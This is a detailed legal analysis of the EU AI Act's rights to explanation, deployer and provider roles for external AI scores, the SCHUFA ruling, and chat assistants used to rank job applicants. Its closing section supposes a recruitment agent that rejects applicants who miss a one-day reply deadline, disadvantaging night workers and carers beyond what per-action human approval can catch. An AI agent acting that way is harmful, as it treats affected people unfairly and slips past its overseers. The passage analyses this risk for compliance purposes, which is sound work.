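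If the vendor withholds information by claiming trade secrecy, a data protection authority can demand it from both the vendor and the employer. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure for settling an applicant's request. Market surveillance authorities can obtain a provider's documentation and, as a last resort, its source code, but they do so to check compliance. An employer that exhausts these options should tell the applicant plainly what it does not know. It may still be in breach, and an authority could reasonably ask why it chose a tool whose results it could not explain.

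A Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice how much a company must disclose under Article 86. In case C-806/24, a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer says an automated system calculated the fees. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), the questions include whether a court can demand the source code and whether a judge must carry out any human review. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that this case and C-245/25 both raise Article 86 but neither can yet succeed on it. The Court may well leave the Bulgarian questions unanswered, because the dispute arose before Article 86 applied and Annex III does not list telephone billing.

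### Does Article 86 add anything to the GDPR?

AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) argues that this right, set out in Article 86, adds only a little. The Commission's original proposal for the Act did not include it and relied on testing, risk management and human oversight to protect people. The *SCHUFA* judgment later widened the GDPR right, which left less for Article 86 to add. But the paper identifies two gaps that Article 86 fills by covering decisions in which people play a real part and systems that use no personal data. An algorithm that selects benefit claimants for officials to investigate could fall into the first gap.

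*The Right to Explanation* (2025) gives Article 86 a larger role because it reads the GDPR as mainly granting rights to information, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation. That reading is difficult to reconcile with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The paper's abstract also criticises Article 86 as structurally weak on enforceability and accountability, and the lack of a deadline supports this criticism.

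BEUC considers the AI Act's right to an explanation essential and argues that the Court's reading of the GDPR also applies to it. Both laws require "meaningful" information, and both aim to help people exercise other rights. The argument is convincing on the need for explanations to be clear and accurate, but weaker on how much detail a person can demand, because the Court based the GDPR right to an explanation largely on the right to contest an automated decision, which the AI Act does not contain.

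Article 86 adds most where a recruiter makes the decision with the tool's help. An employer could avoid the GDPR explanation by showing that its recruiter exercised real judgement, but Article 86 would still require it to explain the tool's role. The employer escapes both duties only if the output did not contribute to the decision, and then there is little about the AI to explain.

Enforcement may be the bigger weakness. The Austrian manual cites studies showing that companies often ignore requests for information or answer them inadequately. BEUC wants guidelines that encourage companies to explain decisions without being asked and require them to give prompt reasons for any refusal. Guidelines could recommend volunteering explanations, but Article 86 gives a right to "obtain" an explanation, so a binding duty to volunteer one would probably need new legislation.

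### Complaining to an authority

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be the person affected, so a trade union could complain about the CV tool. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation.

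BEUC proposes that people first request an explanation and then complain if it suggests a breach. This would work for applicant 217, whose letter shows that nobody opened her CV. It would work less well for faults in the tool's training data. BEUC expects explanations to expose these too, but an account of the main elements of one decision will rarely do so. Article 85 does not require the applicant to ask for an explanation first, and she can also complain if the employer ignores her request.

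## Scores and other outputs from AI run by someone else

So far, the employer in the invented example has been a deployer because it runs the CV-ranking tool itself. Suppose the employer instead sends the 400 CVs to an assessment firm, which scores them with its own AI system and returns a list. The recruiter invites the ten applicants at the top. The applicants face much the same risks, but the employer may no longer have any duties towards them under Article 26.

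The list is an external output, meaning a score, text or recommendation that an organisation relies on but that comes from an AI system run by someone else. The Act does not use this term. Article 26 applies to deployers, who use an AI system under their authority, so the employer's position depends on whether relying on an output counts as using the system that produced it.

### Four ways an external output reaches a decision

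| Case | Example | Who runs the system |
|---|---|---|
| Bought score | An assessment firm scores the 400 CVs | The firm |
| Output from outside the EU | The employer's American parent company ranks the CVs and sends the list | The parent company |
| AI-written material | A former employer uses AI to write an applicant's reference | The former employer |
| AI search summary | The recruiter searches for an applicant's name and reads the summary above the results | The search company, though the recruiter typed the query |

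Businesses and public bodies often buy scores. *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era* describes how those that do not build their own get them from credit agencies and data brokers. In the last two cases there is usually no contract with whoever produced the output, and the recruiter may not know that AI wrote the reference.

If a recruiter logs in to a vendor's tool, uploads the CVs and starts the ranking, the employer is using the system, even if it runs on the vendor's servers.

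### What "under its authority" means

The Act defines neither "use" nor "authority". A law firm's blog post, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), describes the deployer as "generally, the organisation using the technology". This description identifies the deployer for most software, but not when one organisation operates the technology and another acts on the result.

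The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) interpret authority as responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is actually used. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, repeat this and add "(including its outputs)" after the reference to actual use. They also explain that a deployer does not need technical control of the system, as long as it decides how to use it and for what purposes.

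The added words probably mean that whoever runs an AI system is also responsible for what they do with its outputs. They also support treating the employer as a deployer, since the employer decides what to do with the scores. But in the same guidelines, the European Commission excludes those who receive AI-generated content without having authority over the use of the system to generate it. Its example is a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency and does not decide or control whether and how the agency uses AI.

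These guidelines are not binding, and they concern Article 50, which mostly covers chatbots, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content. An authority could argue that a suitability score is different because the recipient acts on it. However, Article 3(4) defines "deployer" once for the whole Act, so it would be hard to give the word a wider meaning in Article 26.

Article 2(1)(c) also supports the narrower reading. It extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text). The legislature therefore treated using an output as different from using the system.

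How this applies to the employer depends on what it agreed with the assessment firm:

- **The employer asks for ten good candidates** and leaves the method to the firm. It resembles the company that commissioned the advertisement, so it is not a deployer.
- **The employer orders an AI ranking**, sets the weight of each criterion and fixes the score below which the firm rejects people. It has decided the purpose and the manner of use, so it probably is a deployer, even though it never logs in.
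- **The employer licenses a tool and pays a contractor to operate it.** It remains the deployer, because the Commission's guidelines say so of organisations that involve contractors under their own responsibility and control.

Many purchases fall between the first two arrangements. An employer may knowingly choose an AI product from a catalogue without changing any settings. The better view is that this choice alone does not make the employer a deployer, since otherwise every customer of a credit agency would be one. Awkwardly, this means an employer can reduce its duties by asking the firm fewer questions and giving it fewer instructions.

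The search summary is the hardest of the four cases. The recruiter typed the query, and the European Commission gives "use" a broad meaning that includes integrating a system into one's own processes. An employer that tells its recruiters to search for every applicant and read the AI summary has made the summary part of its process. But if a summary appears above the links the recruiter was looking for, the recruiter is closer to someone who receives a letter. Either way, Article 26 applies only if the search system is high-risk.

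### Three readings and the duties they leave uncovered

Suppose the assessment firm built its own system and uses it to score applicants for 20 employers. There are three possible answers to who the deployer is. In the table, the firm is the sender and each employer is a recipient.

| Duty | Only the recipient is a deployer | Only the sender is a deployer | Both are deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | Sender, as provider | Sender | Sender, and the recipient for any logs it controls |
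| Assign human oversight | Recipient, without access to the system | Sender, without seeing the decision | Both |
| Monitor and report | Recipient from its own results, sender as provider | Sender | Both |
| Tell applicants about the system | Recipient | Sender | Both |
| Explain a decision under Article 86 | Recipient | Possibly nobody | Recipient |

**If only the recipient is a deployer**, the applicants can turn to the employer that rejected them. But the employer would have to oversee a system it cannot see or stop, following instructions it may never have received. This reading works even less well if the firm licenses its system from a separate vendor, because the firm would then be neither provider nor deployer, although it runs the system and holds the logs. The vendor and the employer would have to keep only the logs they control, so nobody would have to keep the firm's.

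**If only the sender is a deployer**, each duty relating to the system falls on an organisation that can perform it, but some safeguards for the hiring decision are missing. The employer does not have to train its recruiter on the scores or allow time to question them. If the recruiter notices that applicants who took the firm's test on a phone score 15 points lower, Article 26 does not require the employer to tell anyone. The firm may not notice, because it does not know whom the employers hired. A rejected applicant may also have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, and here the employer is not a deployer.

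**If both are deployers**, most of these gaps close. Article 3(4) does not limit a system to one deployer. The duties on logs and input data apply only as far as a deployer controls them, so each company would be responsible only for what it controls. The duties to follow the instructions and assign competent overseers have no such limit, so the employer could be fined for failing to do something only the firm can do. This reading is also hard to limit, because if acting on a system's output makes someone its deployer, a landlord who relies on a bought credit score is one too.

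The second reading best fits the Act's wording and the Commission's guidelines, at least where the recipient has no say in how the sender uses AI. The gaps it leaves are a reason to amend the Act or to add contract terms that close them, but they do not show that the legislature meant something else.

### The Commission's example of a credit agency

The European Commission's draft classification guidelines give the example of a credit agency that uses an AI system to produce credit scores and shares them with a third party. The third party uses the scores to decide on loans or on access to housing, healthcare or telecommunications. The Commission describes the agency as the deployer and adds that a system can be high-risk even if someone other than the deployer uses the score to make a decision.

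This is the clearest official support for the second reading, but the guidelines deal only with whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission does not discuss what duties the third party might have. Still, the heading of the example refers to third parties "other than the deployer", which would be an odd description of a bank that was itself a deployer.

The agency must therefore keep the system's logs, assign overseers and assess the system's effect on fundamental rights under Article 27, which covers credit scoring by private companies. It must also tell people about the system, because Article 26(11) applies to systems that assist in making decisions, even if someone other than the deployer makes the decision. The agency may have no contact with a loan applicant, so it will want the bank to pass on the notice.

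Not every score that affects a loan comes from a high-risk system. According to the European Commission, the credit entry in Annex III does not cover:

- systems that only set prices, even if they rely on data from a credit assessment
- systems solely for non-essential services, such as premium credit cards and holiday loans
- systems mainly meant to detect financial fraud, even if their output may be used in a credit assessment

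The last exclusion matters most for external outputs. A bank could refuse a loan because a fraud score it had bought was high, and nobody would have deployer duties for the system that produced the score. But a system that combines credit assessment and pricing in one process is high-risk.

Public authorities have less room to avoid the rules by outsourcing. Several Annex III entries cover systems for use by public authorities "or on their behalf", and the Commission applies those words to private firms that do part of an authority's work by delegation. If a city pays a company to assess benefit claims with AI, the company's system is high-risk just as the city's own would be. This classification doesn't determine who the deployer is. If the city leaves the choice and use of AI to the company, the company is probably the deployer, not the city.

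### SCHUFA: when producing a score is a decision

The Court of Justice has already ruled under the GDPR on a case in which one company produced a score and another used it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* judgment, a lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit information company. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics.

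OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors it had used and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to act against the company, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

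That court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender made an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, because it had not made the decision. The lender would have to explain it but could not, because it did not have the information. The Wiesbaden court also observed that the score normally determined whether and how a lender would deal with someone.

The Court of Justice agreed that the law should not leave this gap, and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA had acted lawfully. The Wiesbaden court still had to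 decide whether a German law on credit scoring authorised such decisions, and it had already expressed serious doubts about that law.

The ruling can apply to hiring, because a job is also a contractual relationship. If the employer invites the assessment firm's ten highest scorers and ignores everyone else, it draws strongly on the scores. A firm that decides for itself why and how to score people could then be making 400 automated decisions, and would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to make them lawfully. If the firm only processes the CVs on the employer's instructions, the employer is the controller, and the scoring is part of the employer's own automated processing.

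### Does SCHUFA's reasoning carry over to the AI Act?

There is a good argument that it should. The sender-only reading creates almost the same gap in Article 86 that the Wiesbaden court found in the GDPR, because the agency does not decide on the loan and the bank is not a deployer. The European Commission also cites *SCHUFA* in its guidelines on the AI Act's prohibited practices, to support its view that a social score can lead to unfavourable treatment even if one organisation produces the score and another uses it.

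That example does not cover Article 26. The ban on social scoring applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* points out that Article 5 does not mention providers or deployers. The Commission therefore only had to decide whether the score led to the treatment. Article 26 refers to the deployer, so applying it requires deciding who that is.

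*SCHUFA* does not help with that question, because the Court's broad reading of "decision", which the GDPR does not define, made the *producer* of the score responsible. Applied to the AI Act, this reading would put more duties on the credit agency but would not make the bank a deployer.

The reasoning could help more with Article 86 if the agency's score counted as a decision by a deployer. But Article 86 separates the decision from the output the deployer bases it on, and a score is an output. So it may matter what the assessment firm sends. Returning all 400 scores only supplies outputs, but if the firm returns ten names, it has used its scores to exclude 390 people, and each exclusion looks much more like the firm's own decision.

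An extension is also less necessary in practice than it seems. When a bank draws strongly on a score, the applicant can already demand an explanation from the agency under the GDPR, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the right. The remaining gap affects people whose bank gave the score some weight but made a real decision of its own. They can ask the agency for their personal data, but may have no right to learn how the score was calculated or what role it played. A court could close this gap only by stretching the definition of a deployer, and the possibility of large fines is a reason for caution.

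### Outputs produced outside the EU

Suppose the employer's American parent company ranks the 400 CVs and sends the list to the EU. Under Article 2(1)(c), the parent is subject to the Act as a deployer because the employer uses the output in the EU. If the parent also built the system, it is subject to the Act as a provider.

Recital 22 explains that Article 2(1)(c) is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by contracting work out to a country beyond its reach. The recital refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, but the article does not contain that condition. The European Commission takes a similar approach for Article 50. Foreign deployers are covered if they foresee that people in the EU will use the output, but not if it arrives through channels they could not foresee or control. Incidental or unauthorised use in the EU is not enough by itself to bring foreign providers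 under Article 50.

The American parent plainly foresees that its subsidiary will use the list. By contrast, an American background-check company is probably outside the Act if it sells a report to an American customer who forwards it to the EU employer in breach of the contract. If the EU employer is not a deployer either, nobody has duties under Article 26 for a report that may have led to an applicant's rejection.

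Even when the Act applies, it may be hard to enforce, because foreign deployers, unlike foreign providers of high-risk systems, do not have to appoint an EU representative. A Polish regulator, for example, would have to write to a company in Texas, which might not answer. The regulator could more easily question the company's Polish subsidiary, which may also be a deployer if it told its parent what to rank and how. The Commission's guidelines expressly recognise that authority over a system can exist within a group of companies.

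### When an external score becomes input data

The employer's position changes if it feeds the firm's scores into its own CV-ranking tool, because it is certainly the deployer of that tool. The scores are input data under Article 3(33), which covers data that an AI system receives or acquires directly and uses to produce an output. Under Article 26(4), the employer must ensure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls the data.

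The employer can decide whether to use a score even if it does not control how the firm calculates it. Suppose the firm sells a "reliability" score but can supply it for only 280 of the 400 applicants. The other 120 are mostly people who recently moved to the country, and the tool treats a missing score as zero. The employer can see that this data is unsuitable without knowing the firm's formula. It should also ask what the score measures, because a score developed for sales staff may be irrelevant to warehouse work.

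If the vendor built the connection to the firm's scores and the employer cannot switch it off, the employer has much less control. The vendor must then address the problem under its own risk management and accuracy duties. The European Commission might also treat the two products as one high-risk system, since their joint outputs influence decisions about individuals.

Article 26(4) does not mention accuracy, but the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must be able to demonstrate this. The principle applies to a score that the employer stores about an applicant, whether or not the employer enters it into another system.

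Somewhat perversely, an employer that gives an external score a 5% weight in its own tool must check that the score is relevant, while one that rejects people on the external score alone has no such duty under Article 26 if it is not a deployer. The GDPR may still restrict such rejections.

### Scores about companies

Several Annex III entries, including the one on credit scoring, cover only the assessment of natural persons. The European Commission therefore considers a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets to be outside the credit entry, unless it is also intended to evaluate people's own finances. Assessing a business owner's personal creditworthiness to support a loan to their company is also outside the entry, because the company is the main beneficiary. A system intended to assess both people and companies is high-risk.

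Self-employed people are harder to classify. The Commission's draft counts sole traders and freelancers as natural persons, even in their commercial activity. Yet in its example, a system that scores the owner of a business without separate legal personality does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. These two statements are hard to reconcile. A self-employed delivery driver may use one bank account and one van for both work and private life, so a poor business score can also keep the driver from getting a personal loan.

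The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices exclude scores for legal entities from the ban on social scoring in principle, but make an exception if the score combines evaluations of individuals, such as all of a company's employees, and directly affects them. The Commission's draft on high-risk systems has no equivalent exception in its discussion of companies.

Suppose a purchasing manager reads in an AI search summary that a supplier is close to insolvency, and cancels the order. The claim is false, and the supplier has to dismiss 30 workers. Annex III does not list choosing a corporate supplier, so the summary creates no duties under Article 26, whoever the deployer is. The supplier would have to rely on other law, such as contract law or national rules on false statements.

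### Must a company record what outside AI says about it?

After losing the order, the supplier might wish it had kept a record of the summary. Someone could argue that it was already required to keep one, because the Act demands traceability and AI summaries now influence business decisions.

The Act's wording does not support this argument, because Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) concern the logs of high-risk systems and apply to the providers and deployers of those systems. A company does not become a provider or deployer merely because an AI summary describes it. The same is true of an individual, who may have rights under the Act as an affected person but has no duty to collect evidence. A business that sells monitoring of AI answers would have a commercial interest in presenting records of those answers as a legal requirement. Customers who hear this claim can ask which article contains the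 duty.

Keeping a record voluntarily can still be worthwhile, because AI summaries change and a dated copy may be the only proof of what a decision-maker saw. The organisation that relied on the summary has even more reason to keep one. If the recruiter rejects an applicant because of something in a search summary, the employer should save the text, the query and the date, since it may have to answer a discrimination claim or show that it complied with the GDPR.

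### What contracts must cover, and what they can add

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for use in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

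If the vendor's CV tool automatically retrieves the assessment firm's scores, the firm supplies a service used in a high-risk system, and Article 25(4) requires the vendor and the firm to have an agreement. Article 25(4) does not apply if the employer buys the scores and hands them to its recruiter, because the employer is not the provider of a high-risk system. Nor does it apply if the employer types the scores into the vendor's tool, unless doing so makes the employer a provider. An employer that built its own ranking tool is a provider and does need an agreement.

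There is no official guidance on these points yet. The European Commission said in its May draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the guidelines planned for 2026. The terms below are therefore suggestions for an employer that buys scores, arranged by the gap each would fill.

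| Gap if only the sender is a deployer | Useful contract term |
|---|---|
| The employer may not know that AI produced the score | The firm discloses any use of AI, the system's version and its known limits |
| The employer has no logs | The firm keeps each score's log for an agreed period and supplies it on request |
| The recruiter cannot question a score | A named person at the firm reviews disputed scores before the employer sends rejections |
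| Neither company sees the full pattern | The employer reports outcomes by group, and the firm reports faults found by other customers |
| Nobody has to explain the score | The firm gives the main reasons for an individual score within two weeks |

The companies cannot use such a contract to agree that neither of them is a deployer, because an authority will look at who actually decided how to use the system. An applicant usually cannot enforce a contract between two companies, so the employer should also promise explanations in its notice to applicants. If the contract lets the employer set the scoring criteria and decide when the firm must stop using the system, the employer may have enough authority to become a deployer itself. A right to receive information is much less likely to make it one.

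An employer has no contract with whoever produced an AI-written reference or a search summary, but it can set rules for its own staff. For example, it could require recruiters to open the sources behind a search summary before rejecting an applicant because of it. For a reference, the recruiter can phone the former employer and ask whether the person who signed the letter agrees with what it says.

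## General-purpose assistants and agents used in decisions

Suppose the hypothetical employer never buys a CV-ranking tool. In March 2029, its recruiter instead pastes the 400 CVs into a general-purpose chat assistant and asks for the best five. The vendor may never have tested the assistant on hiring, and it is less clear than with a CV-ranking tool who must give the applicants the Act's protections.

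The main provision here is Article 25, which sets out when someone other than the original provider takes on the provider's duties. For recruitment, it applies from 2 December 2027, like the other high-risk rules.

### Does the employer become the provider?

Under Article 25(1), a deployer or anyone else counts as the provider of a high-risk system if they:

- put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, though a contract may allocate the duties differently
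- substantially modify such a system, and it remains high-risk
- modify the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so that it becomes high-risk

Article 25(1)(c) expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. The argument against the employer is that the assistant was not high-risk until the employer used it to select applicants, which gave it a new, high-risk purpose. If that is right, the employer would owe all the provider's duties in Article 16, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

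It is hard to dispute that the purpose is high-risk, because asking for the "best five" is asking for a ranking, even if the assistant gives no scores.

It is less clear whether the assistant "has not been classified as high-risk", because the Act does not specify whose classification counts. If the vendor's view decided this, a vendor that wrongly treated its product as exempt could pass its duties on to its customers. The better reading is that the condition depends on whether the assistant was in fact high-risk under Article 6 before the employer used it.

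The weakest step is the claim that the employer modified the intended purpose. Intended purpose is defined as the one the *provider* sets out in its own materials, which the recruiter has not changed. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose, because the user determines the specific use. Heuking (2025), another law firm, similarly considers the specific intended use of ChatGPT decisive, not how the model works. Both views are sensible, but neither fits the definition easily.

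However, the definition cannot be applied too strictly here. Article 25(1) names deployers, but they cannot rewrite the vendor's documents, so on a strict reading Article 25(1)(c) would hardly ever apply to them. Article 25(1)(c) must therefore cover at least some deployers that adopt a purpose of their own.

Pasting CVs into an assistant a single time seems too little to turn an employer from a deployer into a provider, since it doesn't change the assistant. An employer does much more if it saves standing instructions for ranking warehouse applicants, connects the assistant to its applicant database and tells every recruiter to use it. The law firm Freshfields discusses a similar but less risky arrangement, in which an employer gives ChatGPT or Gemini instructions and company policies so that it can answer staff questions. Freshfields expects that whether customisation turns a deployer into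 a provider will often have to be decided case by case.

### Or was the vendor the provider all along?

Paragraph 12 of the general principles in the European Commission's draft classification guidelines covers systems that the vendor's materials present as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting their use or excluding high-risk uses. The Commission would treat such a system as intended for high-risk uses too, particularly where these are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

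The assistant would then have been high-risk before the recruiter opened it. The vendor would be the provider, Article 25(1)(c) would not apply, and the employer would be an ordinary deployer. (The employer could still become a provider in another way, for example by putting its own name on the assistant.)

Many assistants could meet this test. DLA Piper describes paragraph 12 as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many vendors explicitly mention HR and recruitment in their marketing. The presumption puts the duties on the company that can test the model and profits from marketing it broadly. Article 75(2), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, gives this reading some support. It refers to general-purpose systems that "can be used directly by deployers" for a high-risk purpose, which suggests some people who use an assistant this way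 remain deployers.

Paragraph 12 is open to criticism, though. The Act's definition of intended purpose refers to the use the provider specifies, and a vendor that never mentions hiring has not specified it. The draft also uses foreseeability as evidence of what a vendor intends, but says two paragraphs earlier that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

The presumption would also have very wide effects, because Article 26 has no exception for harmless uses of a high-risk system. On a literal reading, an employer that used such an assistant only to draft newsletters would have to assign an overseer and keep logs. The final guidelines could limit the duties to high-risk uses, but the wording of Article 26 would make that difficult.

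Vendors can avoid the presumption by clearly excluding recruitment in all their materials. Some may prefer to charge customers for permission to use their products for it. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Victoria Hordern of the law firm Taylor Wessing can imagine vendors advertising their products partly on the uses they allow. The article also gives the hypothetical example of OpenAI banning CV screening with ChatGPT for everyone except a few high-value clients. It is unclear whether all of ChatGPT would then become high-risk, or only those clients' use of it. Giving those clients a separate product with its own instructions would probably keep the ordinary version outside the high-risk class. A private exception for the same product would be riskier, because the vendor would no longer be excluding the use consistently.

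### Or is it misuse?

If the vendor consistently excludes recruitment, the employer can argue that it ignored the assistant's intended purpose rather than modifying it. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Pasting CVs into an assistant whose terms forbid recruitment use closely fits this definition. On this view, the assistant never becomes high-risk, so neither company owes the applicants anything under Article 26 or Article 86.

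Accepting the misuse argument would reward the employer for breaking the vendor's terms. It would also leave Article 25(1)(c) with almost nothing to cover, since every deployer that adopts a new purpose departs from the original one. The argument is therefore plausible for an isolated act by one recruiter, but not for an employer that organises its recruitment around the assistant.

The vendor's materials and the employer's conduct together suggest which view fits best:

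| | Employer is the provider | Vendor is the provider | Misuse of a system that is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | Vendor excludes recruitment, but the employer adopts the assistant for it | Vendor markets the assistant broadly without excluding recruitment | Vendor excludes recruitment, and one recruiter ignores this |
| Conformity assessment | Employer, before use | Vendor, before sale | None |
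| Logs | Employer ensures that the system can log, and keeps the logs it controls | Vendor builds in logging, and each company keeps the logs it controls | No duty |
| Human oversight | Employer designs the measures and assigns people | Vendor designs the measures, employer assigns people | No duty, apart from AI literacy |
| Monitoring | Employer runs the monitoring plan and reports incidents | Vendor runs the plan, employer monitors use and informs the vendor | No duty |
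| Notice to applicants | Employer | Employer | None under the AI Act |

The GDPR applies in all three cases. If the recruiter invites the assistant's five choices without looking at anyone else, the other 395 applicants may have received a solely automated decision.

The vendor and ordinary deployers may be exempt under Article 111(2) if the vendor first sold the assistant before 2 December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. An employer that gives the assistant a recruitment purpose in 2029 would have a weaker claim, because the employer arguably puts a new high-risk system into service at that point.

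The European Commission plans to issue guidelines on Article 25, which should help by explaining in more detail when each of the three circumstances in Article 25(1) may arise. As of early December 2026, neither these guidelines nor those on substantial modification, which the European Office of Cyprus also lists, appear to have been published.

### What an employer should ask about the assistant

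If the employer is the provider, it must carry out the conformity assessment. For recruitment systems this is an internal check with no outside body, but the employer still has to produce the evidence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* offers a toolkit for this task, which researchers developed with a bank's software developers and compliance staff. The toolkit turns Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model. The researchers have not yet evaluated it empirically.

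The study divides AI-assisted screening into five stages. A chat assistant may appear to do the first four in one step, which makes it hard to see where something went wrong. The questions below apply the five stages to the recruiter's request.

| Stage | Question for the employer |
|---|---|
| Extracting facts from the CVs | Did the assistant read every page of all 400 CVs, or leave some out because there was too much text? |
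| Putting the facts into a comparable form | Does it recognise equivalent qualifications from different countries? |
| Scoring | What criteria did it use, when the recruiter asked only for the "best"? |
| Shortlisting | Does it choose the same five if the recruiter repeats the request or changes the order of the CVs? |
| Final decision | Did the recruiter read any CVs besides those five? |

The employer can answer some of these questions by experiment. If it runs the same request ten times and gets 14 different candidates, the shortlist depends partly on chance. It can also change only the names on some CVs and see whether the shortlist changes.

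The technical documentation has to describe the data the vendor used to train the model, but experiments like these cannot show what that data was. The study warns that missing information can affect the whole supply chain. If a provider cannot get the information from the model's supplier, it struggles to prove compliance, the deployer then struggles to oversee the system, and the people affected bear the consequences. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act suggest.

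### When the vendor need not help

When a new provider takes over under Article 25(1), the original one stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but must cooperate closely with the new provider. The Omnibus set out what this includes where relevant. According to the amended text by the European Parliament and Council, the original provider must:

- supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance
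- disclose known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- give targeted technical access, including for testing

This duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A clear ban on using the assistant for recruitment would probably be enough, even if it does not mention changing the system.

The vendor's ban therefore keeps the assistant outside paragraph 12 and leaves an employer that ignores the ban without any right to the vendor's help. That employer would owe a provider's duties for a model it cannot inspect, so employers should treat the ban as a reason not to use the assistant for recruitment.

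The exception is badly drafted. It says that "this paragraph" does not apply, but the paragraph also contains the rule that the original provider stops being the provider. Read literally, the exception would mean that a vendor that bans high-risk uses remains the provider. The exception is better read as ending only the duty to help, because the rest of the sentence refers only to cooperation and documentation.

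### Who supervises the assistant

As with the CV-ranking tool, the AI Office supervises the vendor if the vendor's group also built the underlying model, while an employer that is only a deployer normally stays under its national authority. The exceptions in Article 75(1) do not include recruitment. The AI Office also supervises providers of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

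If the national authority suspects that the vendor has broken the rules, it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and the employer will probably have filled the post by then.

Article 75(1) gives an odd result if the employer has become the provider. It applies where the model and the system "are developed by the same provider", and gives the AI Office power over "the providers of those systems". The vendor still developed both, so on a literal reading the AI Office would supervise a small employer that had asked a chat assistant to rank CVs. Recital 31 links the AI Office's role to its supervision of general-purpose models, so national supervision of the employer makes more sense. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can request it through the AI Office, which must supply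 what it considers relevant within 30 days.

### When staff use an assistant without permission

The recruiter may have used a private account without telling anyone. Selecting applicants is the recruiter's job, so the exclusion for personal, non-professional use in the definition of a deployer does not apply. If the employer has forbidden such use, it is less clear whether the employer is using the assistant "under its authority". An employer that has no ban, or knows that staff ignore its ban, will find it hard to deny that the assistant is used under its authority. An employer that enforces a ban has a better argument, but it is still responsible under equality law for the rejections it sends.

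A ban is more likely to work if the employer also provides an approved tool. The employer can block uploads of applicants' files to other services and require recruiters to note in each hiring file whether they used AI. Its AI literacy measures should include examples from recruitment, not just a general course on chat assistants.

If the employer discovers the assistant's use before sending rejections, it should have someone reread the CVs without seeing the assistant's list. It should also save the conversation and check whether uploading the CVs was a personal data breach, which the GDPR may require it to report within 72 hours.

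The saved conversation may be a log under Article 26(6), which covers logs that a high-risk system generates automatically. A chat history automatically records what the recruiter asked and what the assistant answered. If the assistant is high-risk and the history is in a company account, the employer should keep it for at least six months. A setting that deletes conversations after 30 days would probably put the employer in breach. The employer has much less control over a history in the recruiter's private account, although it can ask the recruiter for a copy.

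A chat history is a poor substitute for a ranking tool's log. It may not show which version of the model answered, and it contains no scores for the 395 people the assistant left out. Applicant 217 could not learn from it whether the assistant had read the second page of her CV. If the employer later asks the assistant why it rejected her, it will generate a new explanation, which is not a record of how it made the choice. The vendor may also have replaced the model, so the employer might not be able to test the same one.

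### Why checking single outputs does not suit agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, often using other software, with limited human supervision. An agent told to fill the warehouse post might advertise the job, read the CVs, email applicants with questions, reject most of them and book interviews. Under the Commission's draft, an agent's linked actions are assessed together, so the employer cannot avoid the high-risk rules by describing each email as a minor task.

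Suppose the agent takes 12 actions for each of the 400 applicants. A recruiter who spent 20 seconds approving each of the 4,800 actions would need almost 27 hours, which defeats much of the purpose of using an agent.

The recruiter could also approve every action and still miss a pattern that disadvantages some applicants. The agent might email applicants whose CVs are unclear, give them one day to reply and treat silence as a lack of interest. Everyone has the same deadline, but people who work nights or care for children may miss it more often. A monthly review could reveal this pattern, but only after the agent had rejected these applicants.

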